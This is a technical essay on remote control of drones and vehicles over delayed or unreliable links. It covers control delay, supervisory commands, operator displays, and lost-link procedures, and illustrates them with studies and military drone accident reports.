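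The formula suggests reducing the number of times the operator has to wait, since nobody can make a radio signal travel faster. A computer on the remote machine can do this by making the small corrections itself. Researchers at MIT let operators call up a series of short automatic programs on the remote machine, and found some advantages for tasks that were difficult under direct control. Similarly, an operator who flies a climb by moving and waiting might have to pause five or six times near the top, but one who sends a "climb to 100 metres" command waits once.

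An operator can move and wait only if the machine stays put during the wait. The mechanical hand did, and so does a quadcopter in Position mode, but one in Stabilized mode drifts with the wind. A fixed-wing drone has to keep flying, so it cannot pause during a landing approach, as military crews learned when they tried to land drones over long-distance links.

A drone needs some onboard control even to wait for its operator, whereas the remote hand in the old experiments needed it only when the operator delegated to it. Those experiments therefore probably understate how much a drone gains from onboard control.

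### What a hold command cannot speed up

Suppose the inspection drone is flying at 15 metres per second, with the delays in the budget above, when the crane's jib swings into its path. The operator takes 0.3 seconds to react and the link adds 0.5, so the drone travels 12 metres before the operator's response takes effect, whether the operator pulls back on a stick or presses "hold". If the drone then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs another 37.5 metres to stop, for a total of 49.5. It will hit a jib 45 metres away with either control. Over a two-second satellite link, the total rises to 72 metres.

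The two methods differ once braking begins. An operator in Stabilized mode has to level the drone at the moment it stops. If the operator waits until the video shows it standing still, the drone will keep braking for 0.8 seconds after it stops, and will be flying backwards at 2.4 metres per second when the levelling command takes effect. The operator then has to correct that with the same 0.8-second delay. A skilled operator would level the drone early, but would have to guess the right moment from delayed video. After a hold command, the autopilot times the levelling from its own current measurements.

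Onboard obstacle avoidance can also save some of the 12 metres. If a sensor on the drone detects the jib and the computer starts to brake within 0.1 seconds, the drone needs only 39 metres to stop. This braking needs no command from the operator, so a designer could also add it to a drone flown with sticks.

If a drone can act before its operator, the designer has to decide how long it should wait for instructions. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, studied this question for a drone on course to pass too close to another aircraft, with delays from 0.2 to 10 seconds. Their software models the encounter as a series of choices between waiting and evading. Each second of waiting earns a small reward, but also a penalty that grows as the predicted miss distance shrinks. The software calculates the best choice in every situation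 and maps how long the drone can wait. These waits range from 1 to 40 seconds, mostly between 5 and 10, and are shorter when the two aircraft meet head-on than when one overtakes the other.

In flight, the drone looks up its current situation on the map. It waits for the pilot if the map allows at least 4 seconds and it predicts no loss of safe separation in the near future. Otherwise, the onboard system takes over. If the pilot's command arrives late, the drone checks that it is still safe before following it. If not, the drone looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction. For a late "turn left", that might be a sharper left turn. If there is none, it looks for any safe horizontal manoeuvre, then any safe manoeuvre at all.

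Tabassum and Bai ran 10,000 simulated encounters to compare software that waits for the pilot's command with an onboard system that takes over whenever a command is missing. Averaged over several versions of the test, the drone received 15.81 per cent more pilot commands with the waiting software. When that software had to alter a late command, it matched the pilot's choice of direction 84 per cent of the time. No encounter ended in a near mid-air collision, but the probability of losing safe separation, as the study measured it, rose slightly from 2.36 to 2.81 in ten million per flight hour when the delay varied.

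So waiting gave the pilot more influence without making the flights measurably safer. The test could hardly have shown a safety benefit, because the "pilot" was software that chose its manoeuvres with an avoidance algorithm. A human pilot might have information the drone lacks, such as where the other aircraft is going to land. The simulations do show that a drone can handle several seconds without a command in an encounter if it can detect the other aircraft, and that it can use a late command if the command expresses an intention. A late stick movement would be harder to interpret, because "10 degrees of left bank" could be part of almost any plan.

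### Commands that are already out of date

Even a high-level command can be wrong by the time it arrives. Axios reports that Cummings described an incident in which a Waymo operator told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, when the real light had already turned red. The delay made the instruction wrong even though the car was steering and braking itself without trouble.

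Moving Waymo's remote assistants from the Philippines to somewhere closer, as Cummings suggests, would help only a little. If an assistant abroad takes 1.5 seconds to read the scene and answer, and Waymo's median delays add a quarter of a second in each direction, the answer reaches the car two seconds after the scene it responds to. With an assistant in the United States, the total would be 1.8 seconds. When a command needs some thought, deciding can easily take longer than transmission.

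A better remedy is for the vehicle to check each command against what its sensors detect when the command arrives. Waymo says its cars can reject advice, and Zoox told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its robotaxis would not act on outdated guidance if it was unsafe. These are the companies' own assurances, and a recent case shows that such checks can fail. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

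Markey's office asks whether the assistant was looking at an old picture. That seems unlikely, because several other cars had passed the stopped bus before the answer came, and a delay of a few hundred milliseconds would not hide signals that had been on for that long. The assistant was probably wrong about a current picture. But the car failed to catch the mistake, and the same weakness would let through an answer based on an old picture, since a vehicle that requests help because its own sensor readings are uncertain cannot easily check the reply.

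Some commands are safer than others when they arrive late. "Hold" is nearly always acceptable for a quadcopter, even if the hazard has gone. "Land" is riskier, because a worker may have walked onto the landing spot since the operator last saw it, and "continue" is safe only if the path is still clear. A designer can reduce the risk by making the operator's assumption part of the command, for example "land if the spot is clear", as long as the drone has a sensor that can detect obstacles there.

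### Keeping the sticks despite the delay

One argument for direct control is that many links are short. A pilot on the same street as the drone has little need for a satellite or a distant data centre. In a driving simulator study by Zhang and colleagues, participants coped well with a delay of 200 milliseconds. They took 1.9 seconds longer to complete a 622-metre circuit than with no delay, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took 15.8 seconds longer at 400 milliseconds and 40.3 seconds longer at 1,000 milliseconds.

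The study had only nine participants, and the researchers discarded one person's results because that person drove too slowly. A sample of eight could miss a modest effect. Drivers strayed further from the centre of the road at 200 milliseconds than with no delay, and that difference might have proved real with more participants. Still, there was a clear change between 200 and 400 milliseconds, about where the crossover model predicts trouble.

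Direct control also remains the normal choice for undersea robots, the field in which Sheridan and Verplank proposed supervisory control in 1978. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (Abdullah, Blow and colleagues, 2024) reports that direct operation accounts for more than 75 per cent of undersea robot deployments. It attributes the selective use of supervisory control to cost, training, and incompatible equipment from different makers. Undersea vehicles often have a cable to the ship above, so their operators may not face enough delay to make a change worthwhile. The 75 per cent figure shows what the industry finds practical, not which method causes fewer accidents.

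On slower links, a predictive display can hide much of the delay from the operator. Carnegie Mellon's system for ground vehicles estimates where the vehicle is now from its last reported position, its speed and the current lag. According to NREC, the operator drives a "virtual leader" through a computer-generated 3D view around this predicted position, with safe ground shown in green and hazards in red. The developers report a 60 per cent improvement in speed, controllability and driving errors over an interface without compensation. Zhang and colleagues cite an independent test of a much simpler display that found a 20 per cent improvement among 57 participants.

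The Smith predictor, which dates from 1957, applies the same idea inside the control loop. The control station feeds every command the operator sends into a model of the vehicle. It uses the model to work out how far the vehicle has moved since its last report, and adds this distance to the reported position. If the model is accurate, the operator can steer as if there were no delay.

The prediction fails when something the model does not include affects the vehicle. Prakash and colleagues simulated a car on a 438-metre track with a round-trip delay of 250 to 350 milliseconds, at speeds of up to 26 kilometres per hour. The Smith predictor reduced the steering errors caused by delay in corners and lane changes. In a strong crosswind it led to larger errors, because the control station could not detect the wind until the car had moved. A drone is lighter than a car and has no tyres to resist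 the wind, so this weakness would matter more in the air.

The alternative was to send the car a target position about one second ahead, 30 times a second. A controller in the car used onboard sensors to steer towards the latest target. The car followed the track about equally well with and without delay, even in the crosswind. Part of the improvement came from the controller's ability to slow the car when a turn was too sharp, which the Smith predictor could not do. This made the car up to 25 per cent slower through the slalom. Simple formulas replaced human drivers in all of these runs, and the simulation gave the car its exact position, so the results are best read as a comparison of control methods under ideal conditions.

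Zhang and colleagues tested a related method with human drivers. The driver used an ordinary steering wheel and pedals. A neural network on the vehicle predicted the driver's intended path from the last two seconds of inputs and a laser scan of the surroundings. The vehicle discarded the part of this path that was already out of date because of the delay, then followed the rest with its own steering controller instead of obeying the driver's inputs directly.

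Averaged over completion time, distance from the centre line and steering effort, this method recovered 30 per cent of the performance lost to delay at 400 milliseconds, 49 per cent at 600, 41 per cent at 800 and 27 per cent at 1,000. The benefit shrank at the longest delays because the network had to predict further ahead. When it predicted one second ahead, the final position it predicted was off by half a metre on average, and by more than a metre in about 6 per cent of cases. At 200 milliseconds the method made driving slightly worse, because its prediction errors impaired driving more than the delay did.

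These methods weaken the argument that delay favours buttons. With both the target positions and the predicted path, a person guided the vehicle continuously, but a controller on board did the steering, which reduced the effects of delay. Zhang and colleagues call their method supervisory control, although the driver keeps hold of the wheel throughout. But inferring what the driver means requires a trained neural network, which is occasionally wrong by a metre or more, whereas a command such as "climb to 100 metres" needs no such inference.

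## What a remote operator can see and know

The operator's information about the flight is delayed. It is also incomplete, because a camera and a few instruments have to replace everything a pilot on board would see, hear and feel.

Researchers often study this problem using the engineer Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's three levels as perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. The roof inspector perceives the crane's jib on the video, understands that it lies across the drone's path, and anticipates that the drone will hit it in six seconds.

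An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. An inspector may correctly read a battery charge of 30 per cent without realising that the flight home into the wind needs 35. Another may see the jib and understand the danger, but do nothing because they wrongly believe the drone is about to stop.

### The missing senses

*Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Williams, 2008) compares the sensory information available to pilots on board with that available to operators who cannot see their aircraft. The table gives four of the comparisons.

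| Event | Pilot on board | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Change in noise, vibration, a swing of the nose (with several engines), changed feel of the controls, displays, warning sound | Displays, warning sound |
| Icing | Change in engine and airflow noise, visible ice, vibration, changed feel of the controls, engine displays | Engine displays |
| Stall (the wings lose lift) | Soft controls, quieter airflow, shaking, a sense of sinking, displays, warning sound | Displays, warning sound |
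| Turbulence | Jolts, changed feel of the controls, movement of the view outside, displays | Displays, sometimes a turbulence warning |

An onboard pilot could notice most of the missing cues while attending to something else. A pilot can hear an engine stop while reading a map, but a visual display helps only an operator who is looking at the right part of it. The eye sees fine detail across only about 1 degree of a field of view roughly 200 degrees wide. In an experiment that Williams cites, people had a 100 per cent chance of spotting an airliner 5 miles away when they looked straight at it, but less than a 20 per cent chance when it was 10 degrees off centre.

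Williams also reviewed military accident reports and judged that missing cues had contributed to 3 per cent of Pioneer accidents and to 17 to 19 per cent of accidents involving the Shadow, Hunter and Predator, though many of the reports gave too little detail to be sure. A clearer case is the Predator B whose pilot shut down the engine by mistake in April 2006. A pilot on board would probably have heard the engine stop, but the remote pilot saw the nose dip on the camera view and thought the data link had been lost. An alarm sounded, but the control station used the same tone for every warning, and a technician thought it concerned the satellite connection.

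Supervisory control removes part of this handicap, because the autopilot corrects for gusts that the operator cannot feel. But an operator who sends commands still has to notice when the aircraft fails to carry them out. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs quotes a pilot whose aircraft had a stuck throttle and did not level off at the commanded altitude. The pilot could not feel the climb and noticed it only when the aircraft was 300 feet too high.

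An operator on the ground does not feel the false sensations of movement that can disorient a pilot on board. In cloud, for example, a pilot's inner ear can make a level aircraft feel as if it is turning. An FAA publication cited by Williams attributes 5 to 10 per cent of general aviation accidents to disorientation, and 90 per cent of those accidents are fatal.

Adding cues does not always help. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which sound improved operators' responses to engine failures but not to failures in heading control. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2019) compared pilots who watched a drone directly with pilots who used a monitor or goggles, and found that the monitor improved horizontal accuracy and timing. The drone's camera may show a target better than a distant pilot can see it.

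### A narrow, flat and sometimes frozen picture

Hobbs calls the view from many onboard cameras a "soda straw" picture. Widening the view spreads the same number of pixels over a larger angle. If a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view, each pixel covers about 2.8 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree), while a good eye can resolve about one.

According to Williams, US accident investigators think an aircraft must span at least 12 minutes of arc before a pilot has a reasonable chance of seeing it. By that rule, a person on board could notice a crane hook 30 centimetres across from 86 metres away. An operator watching through the camera would get the same detail only within 31 metres. With the delay and braking figures used earlier, a drone flying at 10 metres per second needs about 25 metres to stop, which leaves the operator roughly half a second to notice the hook. A 30-degree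 lens would nearly match the eye's detail but would show only a third of the width.

A single camera also gives a flat image, so the operator has to judge distance from apparent size, perspective, and, unless the drone is hovering, the way near objects shift faster than far ones as it moves. The video can also absorb too much of the operator's attention. *SafeSpect* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) cites an eye-tracking study in which both beginners and advanced pilots concentrated so heavily on the camera feed that they had near-collisions.

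When the link is weak, compressing the video shortens its delay, but *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) found that heavier compression made the picture worse. With one compression method, fewer than 0.5 per cent of frames took longer than 100 milliseconds to arrive, but late frames could still cluster when the network was bad and the operator needed to act.

The best measurements of how poor video affects a remote operator come from surgical robots. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), cutting the bandwidth from 40 to 30 megabits per second lowered the median rating of the picture from 4 to 1 on a five-point scale, so a modest loss of capacity can ruin a good picture. Two participants said the sound of the robot's motors had helped them judge the timing of its response when they were in the same room.

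*VISTA* (2026), a surgical benchmark unrelated to the modified F-16 of the same name, tested whether trained operators could move objects between pegs over five simulated networks. They succeeded in only 12 per cent of trials on the worst network, where the video lagged persistently behind the instrument, and in 71 per cent on a simulated satellite network. The average quality of individual frames predicted these results poorly.

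Operators may not notice which kind of fault they have. In the blood-vessel study, participants' confidence followed picture quality more closely than the delay they perceived. Operators could therefore trust a sharp but delayed picture too much. Frozen video is particularly deceptive with a quadcopter because it looks the same as a steady hover.

### When the camera and the aircraft point different ways

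Many drones carry a camera that can turn independently of the aircraft. If the nose points north and the camera points east, pushing the stick forward moves the drone north, which is to the left in the picture. To fly towards something in the centre of the screen, the operator has to push the stick right. The operator has to work this out by mentally rotating the view, and do so again whenever the camera or the aircraft turns.

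The same problem arises when a pilot watches the drone directly. If it faces the pilot, its left is the pilot's right. One of the professional pilots who helped Xu and colleagues design SafeSpect said that when GPS fails and the drone starts to drift, "you don't know what command you should use" without knowing its heading.

"Hold", "climb" and a destination marked on a map need no mental rotation, because they mean the same thing whichever way the drone points. "Move 5 metres left" does need it, so a designer who offers that command has to show whose left it means. For control sticks, a designer can correct the problem by having the software interpret stick movements relative to the camera, as long as the operator knows that it does.

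### What each task needs

Hand-flying and supervision depend on information that goes out of date at different speeds. For information that changes steadily, a simple estimate is

longest useful age = error the operator can tolerate ÷ rate of change

The following figures are invented, but plausible for a small quadcopter inspecting a wall.

| Task | Information | Rate of change | Tolerable error | Longest useful age |
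|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying near the wall | Rotation rate | 200 degrees per second, each second | 20 degrees per second | 0.1 s |
| Hand-flying near the wall | Attitude | 30 degrees per second | 5 degrees | 0.17 s |
| Hand-flying near the wall | Distance to the wall | 2 metres per second | 0.5 metres | 0.25 s |
| Hand-flying near the wall | Drift caused by wind | 1 metre per second, each second | 0.3 metres per second | 0.3 s |
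| Choosing "hold" or "divert" | Battery charge | 5 per cent a minute | 2 per cent | 24 s |
| Choosing "hold" or "divert" | Flight mode and planned route | Only when someone or something changes them | None | Until the next change |
| Choosing "hold" or "divert" | Fence and ceiling | Fixed for the flight | None | The whole flight |

The picture in the earlier delay budget was 370 milliseconds old, which is too old for any item in the hand-flying rows. The delay would make no difference to the items in the other rows. An operator using sticks in Position mode needs only one of the hand-flying items, the distance to the wall.

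The supervisor's information also uses far less bandwidth than video. A 100-byte status message sent once a second uses 800 bits per second, while a video stream might use 5 million. If a status message is lost, the next one replaces it. Even if the link loses half of all messages at random, the chance of receiving none for five seconds is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. Real losses often come in bursts, so the risk would be higher, but a supervisor can still make good decisions over a link too poor for hand-flying.

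A drone should report its mode repeatedly, not only when the mode changes. If the only message announcing a change were lost, the operator would indefinitely believe that the drone was still in its old mode.

### What the display has to show

Suppose the inspector's drone has refused to climb to 100 metres because it would have too little charge left to land. A useful display would then contain something like this:

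| Item | Example | What the operator might otherwise get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Hold, at 30 metres | Expecting the drone to continue its route |
| Next action | Will land at 15 per cent battery, in about 85 seconds | Being surprised by the landing |
| Limits in force | Ceiling 120 metres; fence 40 metres to the east | Planning a route the drone will not fly |
| Age of the data | 0.4 seconds | Trusting a frozen picture |
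| Reason for refusal | Climb would leave 18 per cent battery; landing needs 20 | Sending the same command again |

Many control stations fall well short of this. Hobbs lists problems such as poor indication of the current mode, no feedback on the pilot's inputs, and heavy reliance on the pilot's memory to keep track of the flight plan. One pilot put an aircraft into a holding pattern, and it turned the opposite way from what the pilot intended. Another pilot's display showed pitch and roll only as numbers, and the pilot sometimes wrote them down to see how they were changing. Hobbs knew of no published research on how best to show the state of the link, and some pilots relied on a "snowy" camera image as a warning that they were about to lose the link.

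A display can show what the aircraft will do next. Chen and colleagues reproduce one that marks the automation's planned actions with dotted lines. Such a display might have warned the pilot in the holding pattern before the wrong turn began. But an emergency manoeuvre may leave no time for a preview. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), the US Navy's Marcie Langelier said that collision avoidance on its Triton drone had to be automatic and on board, and that the operator should see what the aircraft had done as soon as possible afterwards.

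Showing the operator which commands are safe also helps. Hobbs describes simulations of keeping away from other aircraft that compared a display showing only the traffic with one that also suggested a range of safe manoeuvres. Pilots who saw suggestions reacted sooner, made smaller manoeuvres, and lost safe separation less often and less severely. A display that recommends a single manoeuvre produces even faster responses but is harder to certify.

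### Tests of newer displays

Xu and colleagues tested SafeSpect with 15 experienced drone users, who inspected a building façade in a virtual-reality simulator. They compared an ordinary tablet with two augmented-reality displays that drew flight information around the drone. One always showed everything, and the other switched between an inspection view and a safety view. Both made safety information easier to reach than the tablet did. The switching display also reduced mental load and improved situation awareness without harming the inspection, partly because it showed less at once.

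In *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, Lim, Choi and Yang (2019) tested a simpler change with 30 volunteers, each supervising six simulated drones. The drones flew themselves, and the volunteers had to look for targets in photographs before each drone left its target area. The new display showed the time remaining, changed colour when time was short, and suggested which drone to deal with next. Volunteers completed 97.3 per cent of 170 tasks, compared with 95.4 per cent on the conventional display, and got 90.4 per cent right instead of 88.4. Both gains were statistically significant, but each amounted to about three tasks, and the experiment did not measure flight safety.

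FleetScape gives the supervisor a three-dimensional miniature of the site through a headset. Six experienced pilots used it to supervise five, ten and fifteen simulated drones inspecting five buildings. Xu and colleagues paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display, and asked questions about each of Endsley's levels. The average score for awareness of the drones' status fell from 0.86 out of 1 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen.

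Between the smallest and largest fleets, pilots' scores for perception of the mission rose from 0.65 to 0.80, while their scores for comprehension of it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Part of the rise may come from the perception question, which asked which buildings had drones working on them. With 15 drones and five buildings, a pilot who guessed "all of them" would probably be right. The study did not compare the miniature with an ordinary display, so it cannot show how much the miniature helped.

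### Hazards missing from the display

If a thin cable hangs across the inspection route and the drone's sensors miss it, the display would still show the correct mode, the next waypoint, plenty of battery, and data less than half a second old. The operator could press the hold button but would have no reason to. A label such as "path clear" would make this worse, because it could mean either that there is no obstacle or that the sensors cannot detect the cable.

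A supervisor watching the drone's own video may still misjudge what it will do, because a person and a computer can interpret the same image differently. In a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings described how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made a computer-vision system read it as a speed-limit sign. A supervisor watching the same camera would see a stop sign and assume the vehicle was about to stop.

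FleetScape addresses part of this problem by plotting the surfaces its drones have scanned, coloured by the sensors' confidence. Several pilots used the plot to judge which areas the drones had covered, but one switched it off as clutter and another confused it with the planned waypoints. The plot cannot show an object that no sensor has detected, so a gap might be empty air or a cable the sensors missed.

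The raw video is still valuable as a separate source of evidence. When Xu and colleagues simulated a loss of GPS, the miniature drones appeared in the wrong places, so the pilots used them only for rough positioning and relied on the camera for precision. One pilot usually flew the affected drone by hand to a more open space before handing it back to the autopilot, and so had to steer from the video and judge distances again.

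## What happens when the link is lost

Suppose the roof inspector's drone flies behind a concrete lift tower and the radio signal fades. The control link has two halves, an uplink for commands and a downlink for video and instrument readings. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to air traffic controllers, counts the failure of either half as a lost link. If only the uplink fails, the operator may still be able to monitor the drone but cannot command it, whereas losing only the downlink may leave the drone following commands from an operator who cannot see it.

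### From the first missed message to the landing

Links often fail gradually. In *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues compare this to a phone call on a train entering a tunnel, where the sound breaks up for a while before the call drops. The aircraft therefore needs a rule for when to treat the link as lost, usually a timeout. A clock restarts with each valid message, and the aircraft begins its preset response if the clock reaches a limit.

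The next table shows what happens when a large drone loses its link in controlled airspace. It is based mainly on the FAA notice and on a timeline that Sakakeeny and her colleagues at NASA took from a consultancy's work for the FAA.

| Stage | What the aircraft does | What the operator knows | What air traffic control knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed messages | Flies on as before while the timeout runs | Commands go unanswered or the picture freezes, but the link may return at any moment | Nothing unusual |
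| Timeout expires | Starts its preset response and changes its transponder code to 7400 | The link is lost; the last reported position | The code appears on radar, and controllers look up the aircraft's procedure |
| Hold or continue | Circles, hovers or follows its current route for a set time | What the aircraft should be doing, but not whether it is doing it | Its radar position and planned route |
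| Attempts to reconnect | Keeps listening for the station | Whether a repair or a second link has worked | What the operator tells them |
| Return, divert or land | Flies a stored route to a landing place | The expected route and arrival time | Whether it is keeping to the route; if not, they follow emergency rules |
| End the flight | Comes down at a preplanned point | Where it should come down | The same, if the procedure lists the point |

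A transponder is the radio device that identifies an aircraft on controllers' screens. Its code matters when the link is lost because a remote pilot will probably talk to controllers by radio through the aircraft, so the same failure can cut off that contact too. The pilot then has to telephone the controllers, who have to move all the other traffic out of the way because they cannot tell the drone to turn.

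A large drone that loses its link normally continues as before for a while before it does anything new. A 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, proposed a timeout of 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere. A cargo drone flying at 160 knots would cover about 20 kilometres in 240 seconds. Flying that far without a link is acceptable only if the drone keeps to a route that controllers already know.

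A small drone usually follows a shorter sequence when it loses its link. Lamprecht's *Link Loss (LTE)*, a draft manual page for a drone on a cellular link, describes two lost-communication alerts and a map position that stops updating. The drone then returns home by itself.

### Who flies the aircraft in the meantime

When the uplink fails, a hand-flown drone loses the person who was controlling its flight path. It has to detect the loss, switch to an automatic mode and deal with whatever motion the pilot left it in, possibly halfway through a turn beside a wall. A drone that was already holding its position or following a route does not need to switch, because its autopilot was flying it before the failure and continues to do so. It loses only its source of new instructions. This is the central argument for supervision when links are unreliable.

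For example, an inspector in Stabilized mode might tilt the drone by 10 degrees to start moving along a wall, just as the link fails. Some radio receivers can be set to repeat the last stick position when the signal stops. With that setting, the drone would keep accelerating at about 1.7 metres per second squared. After two seconds it would be moving at 3.5 metres per second, while a drone in Hold mode would still be hovering.

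Many hand-flown drones also return home automatically when the link is lost. For a drone in Position mode, the switch to automatic flight is a smaller change than in other manual modes. If its receiver is set to centre the sticks when the signal stops, the drone will hover until the return begins, as a supervised drone would.

An accident at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023 partly supports both sides. It involved an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the pilot had planned an automatic landing but took manual control because the aircraft was too high on its approach. The aircraft touched down normally and the pilot moved the throttle lever to idle. Three seconds after touchdown, the station lost the uplink. The flight computer set full power to go around for another attempt, and nine seconds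 later the aircraft was back in the air.

Six seconds later, the uplink returned. The aircraft went back to following the pilot's throttle lever, which was still at idle, and stalled within four seconds. The pilot eventually pushed the lever forward but also raised the nose too steeply, which made the stall worse. The $21.5 million aircraft hit the runway and was a total loss.

The aircraft was destroyed by the switch from automatic back to manual control, after the earlier switch to automatic, which the central argument treats as the dangerous moment, had gone well. On the MQ-9, a restored uplink returns control to the pilot's levers only if the aircraft was not already flying autonomously when the link failed. If the automatic landing had gone ahead, the lever's position would probably not have mattered.

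The accident therefore favours supervision, but it does not show that manual flight controls must be removed. A designer could keep the autopilot in charge after a reconnection until the pilot's lever matches the aircraft's actual power setting. MQ-9 crews are supposed to guard against a mismatch themselves, by pushing the lever to full power or switching off the ground transmitter. This crew had had link problems every day of their deployment, and the pilot knew that disconnecting was an option, but neither crew member took either step in the 15 seconds before the uplink came back.

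### How long to wait

A short timeout makes the drone react to brief dropouts that would have ended by themselves. A long one lets it fly further with nobody in control. If the lengths of dropouts follow an exponential distribution, the share that last longer than a timeout t is

share = e^(−t ÷ average length)

The next table assumes 20 dropouts an hour, lasting 1 second on average, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second.

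| Timeout | Dropouts that outlast it | How often the preset response starts | Distance flown before it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 13.5% | 2.7 times an hour | 30 m |
| 5 s | 0.7% | Once every 7 hours | 75 m |
| 10 s | 0.005% | Once every 1,100 hours | 150 m |

A supervised drone covers those 150 metres along a route it has already checked, so it can safely wait for the link to recover. A hand-flown drone that kept its last speed and direction would fly towards whatever was in front of it, so it needs the short timeout and will break off its work more often. This is perhaps the most practical advantage of supervision when a link fails, and the automatic return does not remove it.

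A designer can reduce the trade-off by using two timeouts. A quadcopter could brake to a hover after 2 seconds without a message and fly home only after 10. It would then pause two or three times an hour, which is a nuisance but seldom dangerous, and would hardly ever fly home unnecessarily. A hand-flown drone with an onboard hold mode could do the same. A fixed-wing drone would have to circle, which takes a lot of space, or continue along its route.

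The exponential distribution also overstates the benefit of long timeouts. It implies that a dropout that has already lasted 10 seconds will end after one more second on average. Real dropouts have different causes, and a drone that has stopped behind a lift tower will stay out of contact until it moves. Suppose that 5 per cent of dropouts come from such obstructions and last 30 seconds on average, while the rest still average 1 second. About 17.5 per cent of all dropouts would then outlast a 2-second timeout, and 3.6 per cent would outlast a 10-second one. Waiting the extra 8 seconds would cut the number of preset responses by a factor of about five, rather than about 3,000 as in the simpler model. To choose a timeout sensibly, an operator therefore needs a record of how long individual dropouts last on that link and in that place, not just their average length.

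### When the link comes back

A link that returns for only a moment can be as dangerous as the single reconnection that destroyed the aircraft at Kanoya. An MQ-1B Predator's link returned this way during takeoff on 28 April 2015. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the crew was using a ground transmitter that produced less than 1 per cent of its designed power. The pilot had also failed to switch from the default radio frequency to the assigned one, and two other nearby ground transmitters were using the same frequency or one close to it.

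About 20 seconds into the takeoff run, the Predator lost its uplink. It was moving at more than 40 knots, so its computer followed a preset rule to apply full power and continue the takeoff along the runway heading. The pilot had been adding right rudder to correct a drift to the left, and added more when the aircraft failed to respond. After seeing the lost-link warning, the pilot asked the sensor operator to switch off the transmitter, which would have kept these rudder commands from reaching the aircraft.

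The pilot had to give the instruction three times, and about six seconds passed before the sensor operator stood up and reached the switch. In the stations where the sensor operator had done most of their flying, the pilot carried out this step from an on-screen menu. During the delay, the uplink came back briefly and delivered two commands, idle throttle and a large right rudder input. The Predator swerved towards the right edge of the runway. It then lost the uplink again, returned to full power with its nose wheel straight, and ran off the runway at an angle of about 30 degrees before it was fast enough to fly. The rough ground tore off its landing gear and tail surfaces.

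A "take off" command would not have left an old rudder input waiting at the station. But if a station stores unacknowledged commands and sends them all when the link returns, a drone might receive a "continue" command that the operator gave a minute earlier. Giving each command an expiry time would prevent this, as would keeping the drone in its fallback manoeuvre until the operator sends a new command.

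The downlink can also fail while the uplink still works. On 8 March 2016, the console from which a Predator's pilot was flying locked up, and the crew lost both halves of the link. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017), they transferred control to the second console about 12 minutes later. The lever there had been serving as the zoom control for the camera. Once the transfer took place it became the throttle, and it was at idle. (A similar mismatch between two consoles had shut down the engine of the Predator B that crashed in April 2006.)

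The uplink and downlink both returned for five to seven seconds, long enough for the crew to see that the Predator was flying its emergency mission, the stored route back to base. The picture then froze again. A satellite ground station had cut off the crew's transmissions. This would have kept the aircraft on that route, but the instructor in the control station asked for the transmissions to be restored. That brought back the uplink but not the downlink, so the aircraft turned off its route and began to follow the crew's settings while the crew believed it was still flying home by itself.

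Those settings included two automatic modes, one for heading and one for airspeed, so the crew were no longer flying by hand in the ordinary sense. With the throttle at idle, the autopilot could maintain the airspeed only by descending, so the aircraft descended, probably for about 15 minutes in all, until it hit the ground. Each setting was valid, but nothing on board checked where they would lead in combination. Checking the predicted path for a possible fallback would probably have prevented this crash, whether the settings came from a lever or a menu.

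The March 2016 crash also shows a gap in the timeout rule. An aircraft that measures only the time since its last valid command will not start its preset response if only the downlink fails. The operator has to cut the uplink to trigger it. The crew's lost-link checklist began with that step, but they could not carry it out on the locked console, and the separate checklist for changing consoles did not include it. Air Force Times' *Air Force Predator crash blamed on crew error, datalink failure* (2018) reports that a month earlier, another Predator had crashed about 10 miles from its base after a datalink failure led to "ill-informed control inputs".

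### When the preset response is wrong

A preset response is only as good as the information the operator stored before the link failed. Just before the March 2016 failure, the crew forgot to move the starting point of their emergency mission and flew past it. On a construction site, a return altitude of 60 metres might clear every roof when the inspector sets it in the morning, but not a crane that workers put up at noon. Lamprecht's manual warns that an automatic return without a pilot's control could damage the drone or other property, or injure people.

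Even an up-to-date route can be a poor choice. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 flights by uncrewed cargo aircraft into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, among about 4,700 real flights recorded on one morning in January 2022. They counted how many other aircraft each drone came too close to. The recorded flights could not move aside, so the counts are a rough measure of the work controllers and other pilots would have had.

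A lost-link procedure that is easy for controllers to predict can still send a drone through heavy traffic. For drones arriving from the south-east, the standard procedure led straight across the busy airspace of Dallas–Fort Worth and over its main airport. The median drone on that route came within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of six other aircraft, compared with five on the normal route and three on a longer route around the busy area. From two of the other directions, the standard procedure avoided the worst of the traffic, and the number of such encounters changed little or fell slightly. From the north-west, the standard procedure followed the normal route.

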